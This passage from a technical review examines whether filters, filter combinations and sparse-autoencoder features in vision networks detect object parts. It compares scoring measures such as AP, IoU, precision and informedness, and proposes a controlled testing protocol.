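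In the example with two filters, the encoder could compute A − B, B − A and A + B − 1.2. The feature values would then be (1, 0, 0) for a wheel, (0, 1, 0) for a leg and (0, 0, 0.2) for an ear. The decoder can recover the ear's activation on each filter by multiplying 0.2 by 3.5.

The training objective rewards only accurate reconstruction with few active features. The learned features may therefore not be ones people can name, and experiments are needed to test whether they match object parts.

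Most of the experiments use vision transformers. These networks divide a picture into patches and describe each patch with a list of numbers, but they don't have convolutional filters in the sense used so far. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) is an exception because it studies InceptionV1, a convolutional network. One of the network's layers combines groups of filters of different sizes. For features that matched parts of animals, the 5-by-5 group accounted for about 40% to 60% of the feature. These features evidently draw on filters from across the layer, which fits the idea of looking for part detectors in combinations of filters rather than in single filters. The comparison doesn't measure how well the features detect the parts, though.

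### Testing the features against labels

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on two transformers, CLIP and DINOv2. They compared the features with labelled attributes of birds, such as belly pattern, and with labelled objects in everyday scenes. For each label, they chose up to three features and predicted that the label applied whenever any of them was active. They scored these predictions with F1, which is 2PR/(P + R) for precision P and recall R.

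Groups of features matched the labels better than single features did, just as filter combinations did better than single filters. A sparse autoencoder therefore doesn't necessarily give each concept one feature. All the autoencoders scored well below a linear classifier trained on the labels, so the matched features lacked some of the information about these attributes.

Klotz and colleagues then used an image generator to change one attribute in a picture, such as giving a plain-breasted bird a spotted breast. A feature that tracks spotted breasts should then switch on. For one common type of autoencoder tested on birds, the match with the labels kept improving as the number of features grew to 2,048, but the response to edited pictures peaked at a much smaller number and then fell sharply. The larger sets contained features that coincided with the labels without responding to the labelled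 attribute.

These tests used one list of features for the whole picture, so they don't show whether a feature fires in the right place. A feature often fires on only part of the object. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, found that the activation maps of standard autoencoders have holes inside the object they should cover, and that different features fire in neighbouring patches. They attribute this partly to the training objective, which treats every patch separately. Shuffling the patches would leave the objective unchanged, so training doesn't favour a feature that covers a whole staircase over several that cover scattered pieces of it.

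Their remedy is to split each patch's features into a smooth group, which should agree with the neighbouring patches, and a local group for edges and small details. They tested it on DINOv2 with labelled regions such as grass, ceilings and paintings. For each class, they took the feature with the best F1 and expressed its score as a percentage of the F1 of a linear classifier trained on the labels. For one type of autoencoder, this percentage rose from 57.5 to 65.4. A measure of how well the features follow region boundaries rose from 15.5 to 25.9. However, reconstruction became less accurate, mostly for fine detail, which could matter for small parts such as eyes.

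Benou and Riklin Raviv (2026), in *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested localisation on actual parts. They used PartImageNet, which has outlines for parts such as the head, wing and tail of a bird, and trained an autoencoder with 8,192 features on patches from a CLIP transformer. They compared it with PatchSAE, an earlier sparse autoencoder for patches, and with CFM, another method that learns localised concepts:

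| Method | Locality | Consistency | Impurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchSAE | 32.2 | 13.1 | 0.353 |
| CFM | 44.3 | 15.3 | 0.333 |
| Benou and Riklin Raviv | 49.1 | 21.8 | 0.206 |

Locality measures how well a feature's map matches a part's outline. Consistency measures whether the same features activate on the same part in different pictures. Impurity measures how far features spread over several parts, so lower is better. The new method is clearly better than the older ones at locating parts. Its consistency is much less impressive, which suggests that a part often activates different features in different pictures.

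Benou and Riklin Raviv also tested whether a classifier built on these features uses them. Switching off the feature that best matched a snake's body, only in the area of the body, lowered the probability of the predicted class by an average of 16.7 percentage points. Switching off random features had almost no effect. The snake's body was among the parts with the largest effects. Benou and Riklin Raviv trained this classifier themselves, so the test doesn't show that CLIP uses the feature in the same way.

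Chiaburu and colleagues used three transformers to compare several standard measures for judging autoencoders without part labels, including reconstruction accuracy and the similarity of the images that activate a feature. They also had a language model guess what a feature responds to from captions of image patches, then predict the feature's activations on other images. The standard measures didn't correlate with each other or with the accuracy of these predictions. A good score on one of them therefore can't replace a test on labelled parts.

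### Filters and learned directions under the same score

Checking whether learned features match parts better than filters do requires testing both the same way. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) did this for five convolutional networks in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*. Their method learns weighted combinations of the last convolutional layer's filters, each with a threshold. It is trained so that every position in an image passes only a few thresholds and no combination fires nearly everywhere or nowhere. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it doesn't try to reconstruct the activations. It also uses the network's own weights, through a training objective that encourages the classifier to be uncertain where every combination is at its threshold.

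They then labelled the combinations with Network Dissection, using the usual IoU threshold of 0.04. In a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, they compared 512 filters with 512 learned combinations. Similar numbers passed the threshold, 414 filters and 407 combinations, but the filters matched only 204 different concepts, while the combinations matched 264 or 269, depending on the version of the method. For parts, 11 filters matched 8 different parts, and 10 or 11 combinations each matched a different part. The combinations therefore matched more concepts because they duplicated each other less, but the gain for parts was very small. That gain disappeared when they learned fewer combinations. A set of 448 matched only 5 or 6 different parts, and a set of 384 matched 6 or 7.

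Averages over all types of concept show a clearer improvement in how well each detector fits its label. These are the results for the version aimed at interpretability, with as many combinations as filters in each network:

| Network | Detectors | AP, filters | AP, learned | IoU, filters | IoU, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 512 | 43 | 51 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| ResNet-50 | 2,048 | 26 | 43 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
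| EfficientNet | 1,280 | 29 | 36 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Inception-v3 | 2,048 | 31 | 54 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| VGG-16 | 512 | 29 | 31 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

The improvement is large in ResNet-50 and Inception-v3 but slight in VGG-16, the only one of these networks also used in the older experiments on parts. In the rotation test, single filters did better than random mixtures, but these results show that well-chosen mixtures can do better still, at least in some networks.

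Doumanoglou and colleagues learned the combinations from the same image collection that supplied the labels for scoring, but without using the labels. The filters were learned from other images, which puts them at some disadvantage in the comparison. Although the combinations matched the labels better than the filters did, they didn't always influence the classifier more. In ResNet-18, the average sensitivity was 0.61 for the combinations and 0.69 for the filters, on a scale from 0 to 1. In VGG-16, it was 0.91 for the combinations and 0.87 for the filters.

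### Does having more candidates explain the gain?

The clusters of Wang and colleagues and the combinations of Doumanoglou and colleagues both did better than single filters in convolutional networks. A larger number of candidates doesn't explain either result, because neither method had more candidates than there were filters. The evidence for parts in particular comes mainly from the clusters. The clear gains in the second study are averages over all types of concept, and in the ResNet-18 the learned combinations matched at most two or three more parts than the filters did.

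A sparse autoencoder with more features has more chances to match a label by luck. Klotz and colleagues found that even untrained autoencoders, with random weights, matched the labels better as the number of features grew, so they subtracted the untrained score before comparing autoencoders of different sizes. If the scores of useless features follow a bell curve, the best of 512 will be about 3.0 standard deviations above average, and the best of 8,192 about 3.8. The true difference may be smaller because real features are not independent of each other, but it still favours the larger set.

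This could matter for the PartImageNet results. Benou and Riklin Raviv compared learned features only with other learned features and did not score the transformer's raw outputs, so the locality of 49.1 doesn't show whether the autoencoder improved on those outputs. Mencattini and colleagues matched the number of features when they compared their autoencoder with a standard one, so extra candidates can't explain their gain. But they measured that gain against another autoencoder, on a transformer, and for regions such as grass and ceilings.

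For a direct test, a sparse autoencoder could be trained on AlexNet's layer 5 and its features compared on PASCAL-Part with the layer's 256 filters and the features of an untrained autoencoder of the same size. The best candidate for each part would be chosen using labels on one set of photographs, and its AP would be measured on another. If the trained features beat both the filters and the untrained features on cats' tails or people's feet, where the genetic search found almost nothing, that would show that the layer contains part detectors the earlier methods missed.

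## What detection scores can and cannot show

In layer 5 of the same AlexNet, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues counted 34 detected parts by AP, 59 by human judgement and 71 by recall. Other researchers used different labels, images and thresholds, which makes results even harder to compare across studies.

Some of the differences are easy to miss. For instance, Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, computed IoU only over images that contain the concept, so a combination for wheels loses nothing by firing on pictures without wheels. The table lists the main cases:

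| Study | Detector | Scored against | Images | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and colleagues | One filter | 15 bird part positions | Held-out bird photographs | None | Average error 0.16 of the box diagonal |
| Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, single filters | One filter with a box regressor | Part boxes | Crops of the part's own class, also used for fitting | AP above 30 | 23 of 105 parts |
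| The same, genetic search | Union of about 19 filters | Part boxes | The same crops | AP above 30 | 34 of 105 parts |
| The same, naming | One filter | Annotators' judgement | Top 10 crops per class | 7 of 10 alike | 59 of 105 parts |
| Bau and colleagues | One filter | Outlines of 1,197 concepts | Uncropped photographs | IoU above 0.04 | Five times as many concepts as random mixtures |
| Fong and Vedaldi | Weighted sum of up to 256 filters | Outlines of 682 concepts | Held-out photographs containing the concept | IoU of the best single filter | Reached for 75.7% of concepts |
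| Wang and colleagues | Cluster over 512 filters | Keypoints | Held-out crops of one class | None | AP of 45 for cars, against 38 for single filters |
| Doumanoglou and colleagues | Weighted sum with a threshold | Outlines | Photographs also used for learning, without labels | IoU above 0.04 | 10 or 11 parts, against 8 for single filters |

An AP of 30 on crops of cars and an IoU of 0.04 over a whole image collection are on different scales, so the counts of 34 and 8 don't show which network detects more parts. Comparisons within a study are more reliable because both sides are tested on the same images and labels. Even these can mislead if one side had many more attempts, as the genetic search did.

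### One unit, several verdicts

*Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* (Gale, Martin and colleagues, 2020) measured how much the choice of score matters by applying several scores to the same units of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. The scores were calculated on the 721,536 images that the network classified correctly.

Their main example is unit 1199 of fc6, the first fully connected layer. This unit isn't a convolutional filter, since it draws on the whole image and has only one activation per image. They also tested it on an object class, the monarch butterfly, rather than on a part. But the same problem of choosing a score arises when testing convolutional filters on parts.

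Of the 60 images that activate the unit most strongly, 59 show monarchs, for a precision of 98%. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues required only 75%, so the unit is a monarch detector by their standard. It also scores 0.92 out of 1 on the selectivity index that Morcos and colleagues used. But the collection has 1,241 monarch images, so the top 60 include less than 5% of them, and 72 monarch images don't activate the unit at all.

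A lower threshold finds more monarchs but lets in more of everything else. To balance the two, Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold with the highest informedness, which is

informedness = R − F

Here R is recall and F is the false-alarm rate, the share of images from other classes that activate the unit above the threshold. The unit's highest informedness is 0.82. At the threshold that gives this score, they report, over 99% of the images that activate the unit show something other than a monarch.

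The scores differ just as much over a whole layer. Of the 2,239 units analysed in the second fully connected layer, 1,487 had a selectivity index above 0.9, but only 14 had a precision above 0.9. The best unit in the network ranked 8% of the images in a class above every image from any other class.

The selectivity index can be very high because it compares average activations, and most units do not respond to most images. A unit that responds to one image of a monarch butterfly and to no others has a perfect index of 1. The unit with the highest index in any hidden layer, 0.94, had a precision of only 0.11 among its top 100 images. Morcos and colleagues had warned of a different problem, that a unit with a little information about every class would get a low index, and they repeated their analysis with another measure.

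Methods for identifying what a convolutional filter detects can disagree in a similar way. People saw dogs in images generated to activate filter 183 in layer 5, and the photograph that activated the filter most was of a retriever, but the class with the highest selectivity index was "monitor".

Gale and colleagues also used 100,000 images, 300 of them of buses, to check filters that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors. In a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the filter with the highest IoU for buses (0.11) had no buses among its top 100 images. Another filter, with an IoU of 0.08, had 58.

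This test slightly underrates the filters. Each ImageNet photograph has only one label, so when a filter responds to a bus in a photograph labelled "traffic light", the response counts as a false alarm. The test would underrate a part detector even more, because a perfect wheel filter would also respond to cars and bicycles and so score very poorly as a bus detector.

Different scores also give conflicting results for faces. Lado and Dobs (2025), in *Selective Is Selective, or Not?*, applied four common measures to a VGG-16 trained on both faces and objects. One measure classed up to 20% of units (single positions in a feature map) as face-selective, while the other three classed at most 3%. When they combined each filter's positions into one value, a different measure gave the highest count, at up to 35% of filters.

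### How AP relates to being a detector

Gale and colleagues suggest that a unit might reasonably count as a detector if, at some threshold, it has more hits than misses and more hits than false alarms, which means that recall and precision are both above 0.5. This is a fairly mild version of the requirement that a detector fire on most instances of a part and on little else.

AP is only loosely related to this standard. Under the PASCAL VOC rules, any detector that meets it has an AP above 25, because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25. But a detector that fails it can score as high as 75 if its precision is perfect for the first half of the instances and 0.5 for the rest. An AP between 25 and 75 therefore doesn't show whether a combination meets the standard.

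The combination for cats' heads (59.1) and the single filter for people's heads (58.2) both fall within this range. Bottle bodies (87.3) and cows' torsos (78.8) score above it, but the usual position of these parts in the crop may account for much of their scores. Reporting the highest recall at which precision is still above 0.5 would answer the question directly, and this can already be computed from the ranked detections.

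### The effect of rarity

The figure of over 99% for the monarch unit depends heavily on how rare monarchs are. Suppose a class appears in 1 image in 1,000, and a detector has a recall of 0.9 and a false-alarm rate of 10%. In every 1,000 images, it produces an average of 0.9 hits and 99.9 false alarms. Its precision is 0.9/100.8, or below 1%, even though it separates the class from everything else quite well.

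If π is the share of images that contain the class, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

With the same recall and false-alarm rate throughout, precision changes as follows:

| How common the class is | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 image in 2 | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% |

Monarchs are 1 in 581 of the images that Gale and colleagues used. The unit's informedness of 0.82 and the 72 monarchs that don't activate it imply that, at the best threshold, it fires on between 82% and 94% of monarchs and at most 12% of other images. Since 12% of the other images is about 86,000, at most about 98.7% of the unit's firings are on other classes, slightly less than the paper reports. If the collection had equal numbers of monarchs and other images, the unit's precision would be at least 88%.

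(The paper also calls the 99% a "false alarm rate", although it defines that term as the share of other images that exceed the threshold, which is at most 12% here.)

So the unit carries a lot of information about monarchs, and the next layer can combine that with evidence from thousands of other units. But on its own, the unit still fires mostly on other things in ImageNet. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, warn that people easily misread specificity, which is 1 − F, when a class is rare. A detector with 90% specificity still fires on 10% of the images that lack the class, and these false alarms can outnumber the correct detections. A study of detectors should therefore report recall, the false-alarm rate and how common the class is, so that readers can work out the precision in other settings.

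Recall alone is not enough to show that a neuron detects a concept. In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025) confirmed a neuron's label if at least 80% of web images of the concept activated the neuron. This rule confirmed labels for 32 of the 64 neurons in a fully connected layer. The neuron labelled "fence" fired on 98.75% of fence images, but it also fired on 77.85% of non-target images.

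If that figure is the share of other images that activate the neuron, as the paper's statistical test suggests, the label is nearly useless for prediction. In a collection where 1 image in 10 shows a fence, the neuron's firing would raise the chance of a fence from 10% to only 12%. The neuron for "crosswalk" is more informative, although it barely passed the test and the fence neuron passed easily. On the same reading, it fires for 81.25% of crosswalk images and 23.42% of others, so its firing would raise the chance of a crosswalk from 10% to 28%.

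Rarity also affects how hard it is to reach the AP threshold of 30 for parts. A box placed by guesswork often hits a horse's torso but almost never a cat's eye, so the threshold is easier to reach for torsos than for eyes.

### Two checks on the score itself

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, examined 18 scores for judging whether a label describes a neuron. They begin with a simple example. A "pets" neuron sees six images, of a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and fires on the first three. Four possible labels score as follows:

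| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The right label for the neuron is "pet", and only IoU is higher for "pet" than for the other labels. Precision is just as high for "animal", because every image that activates the neuron shows an animal, and recall is just as high for "dog" and "cat", because the neuron fires on every dog and every cat.

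The names in this table follow the usual practice in detection studies. Oikarinen and colleagues swap them because they treat the label as a prediction of when the neuron fires. Their "recall" is the share of firings on which the concept is present, which detection studies call precision. Their finding that "recall" is unreliable is therefore a criticism of studies that look only at the strongest activations.

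Their two checks generalise the example. The first removes half of a concept's labels at random, which makes the label too narrow, like "dog" for the pets neuron. The second adds about as many false labels as there are true ones, which makes the label too broad, like "animal". A good score should fall in both checks, and it passes if it falls noticeably for more than 90% of neurons in each, both on real neurons from vision and language models and on idealised ones.

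The table gives the share of real neurons for which each score fell:

| Score | Labels removed | Labels added | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest inputs only | 98.7% | 0% | No |
| AUC | 95.0% | 59.2% | No |
| AUC, inverse | 52.8% | 100.0% | No |
| Mean difference | 59.8% | 99.3% | No |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
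| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |
| The same area, inverse | 99.2% | 95.6% | Borderline |

The mean difference is the neuron's average activation on images with the concept minus its average on the rest. AUC, in the version a detection study would use, is the chance that a randomly chosen image with the concept activates the neuron more than a randomly chosen image without it. Oikarinen and colleagues call this version "inverse".

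Most of the failures come from rare concepts. Suppose 10 of 10,000 images show a wheel, and a filter has an activation of 1 on those 10 and 0 on the others. Removing five of the wheel labels makes half of the images that activate the filter count as false positives, so precision and IoU both fall from 1 to 0.5. AUC falls only from 1 to 0.99975, and the mean difference from 1 to 0.9995, because the five unlabelled images are a tiny share of the 9,995 that now count as having no wheel.

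AP, as studies of parts compute it, corresponds to the last row, because the activations rank the detections and the labels decide which are correct. It passed the test on real neurons, and in theory it fails only if half of the data has the concept. In that case, doubling the number of labels labels everything, so no detection can be wrong. Few parts are that common in ordinary photographs, though a torso appears in most crops of a horse.

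Oikarinen and colleagues also tested the scores on neurons whose function they already knew, such as the output neurons for each class. They measured how well each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones across all neurons, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Correlation did best, at 0.88, while IoU and F1 reached 0.81. The inverse area, the score closest to AP, reached only 0.69. One likely reason is that AP depends on how common a concept is, which makes it poor for comparing different labels. It is better suited to comparing two detectors for the same part.

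These checks help rank the evidence from earlier experiments. Annotators who saw only a filter's ten strongest crops could not tell when a label was too broad. If a filter fires only on wheels seen from the side, all ten crops show wheels and "wheel" looks correct. More recently, *LINE* reported highly statistically significant gains over earlier naming methods in AUC and mean difference. Both scores are still biased towards labels that are too narrow, so the paper's experiments that removed objects from photographs are better evidence for its labels.

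Oikarinen and colleagues present the checks as necessary but not sufficient. IoU passes both, but that doesn't show 0.04 is a strict threshold, and neither check would reveal whether a detector relied on where a part usually is.

### What a high AP leaves open

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues used crops that contain only the part's own object class, so a high AP on them doesn't rule out many false alarms on other things. For example, a set of filters might detect both wheels in every crop of a car and add two equally strong false alarms per crop, for a precision of 0.5. If the test also included 19 crops of other things for every car, and the set fired once on each, just as strongly, its precision would fall to 2/23, or 9%.

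A filter with a high AP may also respond to something that accompanies the part. The box regressor makes this harder to notice because it can move a box from the shadow under a car up to the wheel if the distance between them is fairly constant. The usual layout of the crop can also raise scores, as the torso scores of layer-1 filters suggest. Testing on new photographs does not solve the problem if the same cue is present, which is how some car probes could do well without any labelled cars in their training data.

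Artificial images can separate a part from its surroundings. *Curve Detectors*, an article in the online journal Distill, reports that filters in InceptionV1 that respond to curved lines kept responding when the radius, colour, brightness and texture of drawn curves varied. The article also examined photographs at many levels of activation, to check whether the filters responded more weakly to something other than curves. A similar test for wheels could show a wheel on a blank background, then the car it came from, with and without its wheels. A filter that responds to both car images but not to the wheel alone isn't a wheel detector, whatever its AP.

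A high AP also does not show that the network uses the filter. Lado and Dobs ranked the filters in the last convolutional layer of their VGG-16 by the effect of removing them, and the best of their four selectivity measures had a correlation of only −0.29 with that ranking. (The sign is negative because rank 1 is the most important filter.) Yet classifiers that identified people from the filters chosen by each measure were about equally accurate. Filters can evidently contain useful information about faces even if removing other filters does more damage.

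### What a low AP leaves open

A filter with a low AP for every labelled part may still detect a part, since annotators also named parts that PASCAL-Part doesn't label, such as a train's headlight. The figure of 34 is the number of labelled parts with a detector, so it can't show how many of the 256 filters are part detectors.

A filter may also detect only a smaller piece of a part, and such a filter could easily pass one test but do poorly on the other. For example, a filter that responds only to the hub of a bicycle wheel can still get a high AP for "wheel", because the regressor can enlarge its box. Network Dissection doesn't enlarge the filter's region, so if the hub makes up 10% of the wheel, a filter that marks every hub perfectly has an IoU of at most 0.10 with wheels.

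Poor localisation can also lower AP, especially for small parts. Rescoring the same detections at a lower IoU threshold, such as 0.1, would help show whether this is the problem. If the AP rises steeply, the filter was finding the part but placing its boxes badly. The box that fits best on average should be rescored at the same threshold, since a lower threshold also makes guesses more likely to count as correct.

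People can rate images for parts that lack labels. The images need to include weak and zero activations as well as the strongest ones, so that the ratings can reveal both the headlights that a filter misses and the other things it fires on. According to *Beyond Top Activations* (2026), one online worker's rating of one image costs about $0.004. Three ratings for each of 1,000 images would cost $12 per filter, or about $3,000 for all 256 filters in layer 5.

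### A protocol for testing filter combinations

A stronger version of the genetic-search experiment could use the same network and the same part labels. It would take these steps:

1. **Split the photographs into three sets.** Fit the box regressors on one set, choose the filters on another, and compute the reported AP on the last. All crops from one photograph should stay in the same set. A part with 11 examples would have about four in each, too few for a meaningful score, so the rarest parts would have to be left out.
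2. **Penalise size.** Subtract a fixed amount from the AP for each filter during selection, and choose the amount before looking at the scoring set. Repeating the search with several penalties would show how much AP each additional filter contributes.
3. **Measure what position alone can achieve.** Place the part's average box, relative to the crop, in every crop. A filter combination should clearly beat this AP.
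4. **Repeat everything with random weights.** Run the same fitting and search on an untrained network with the same architecture. This shows how much AP comes from the architecture, the regressors and the 20,000 attempts.
5. **Repeat everything with shuffled labels.** Give each crop the part boxes from another crop of the same class, fit and select on those, and then score against the true boxes. The shuffling keeps the usual sizes and positions of the part but breaks their connection with what is in the picture.
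6. **Add images of other classes.** Run the chosen filters and regressors on crops of every class, count detections on objects without the part as false alarms, and report how common the part is.
7. **Remove the chosen filters.** Set them all to zero and compare the damage with that from removing the same number of equally active filters.

The controls in steps 4 and 5 need to go through the whole procedure, because fitting can make an arbitrary starting point look good. For example, *Lost in Read-out* (2026) describes a method that picks one neuron in a model that handles both images and text, and uses it to improve the model's judgements of image quality. The control replaced that neuron with random ones and kept the same fitting procedure. In the smallest model, only 1 of 5 random neurons in each of two groups was clearly worse than the chosen one. In two other models, 3 to 5 of every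 5 were clearly worse. Without the control, the improvement in the smallest model would have looked like evidence for that particular neuron.

Randomising a network is a common check on maps that highlight the pixels behind a prediction. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026), for example, describes resetting the weights of ten randomly chosen layers and, separately, shuffling the pixels of the test images. A map that hardly changes can't depend much on what the network learned, in the first test, or on what the picture shows, in the second. The same reasoning applies to a filter combination's AP.

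The main studies each took some of these steps:

| Step | Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues | Bau and colleagues | Fong and Vedaldi | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate images for fitting | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Separate images for selection | No | No | Yes | No |
| Position-only control | No | No | No | No |
| Random-weight control | No | Yes | No | No |
| Shuffled-label control | No | No | No | No |
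| Limit on size | No | One filter only | Tried several sizes | No |
| Images of other classes | No | Yes | Only for classification | No |
| Removal of the chosen filters | No | In a later study | No | No |

Some of these gaps matter less than others. A position-only control matters most for Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, because only their detectors used position as an input. Bau and colleagues fitted only each filter's activation threshold, and their rotation test partly serves as a control, since the random mixtures were scored on the same images and labels, with the same number of candidates. Fong and Vedaldi chose the best single filter on training images and scored it on others, but their finding that parts need about eight filters comes from the same images they used for scoring.

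Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues removed some filters, but not the sets that the genetic search had found for each part. Removing those sets would need no new labels or training.
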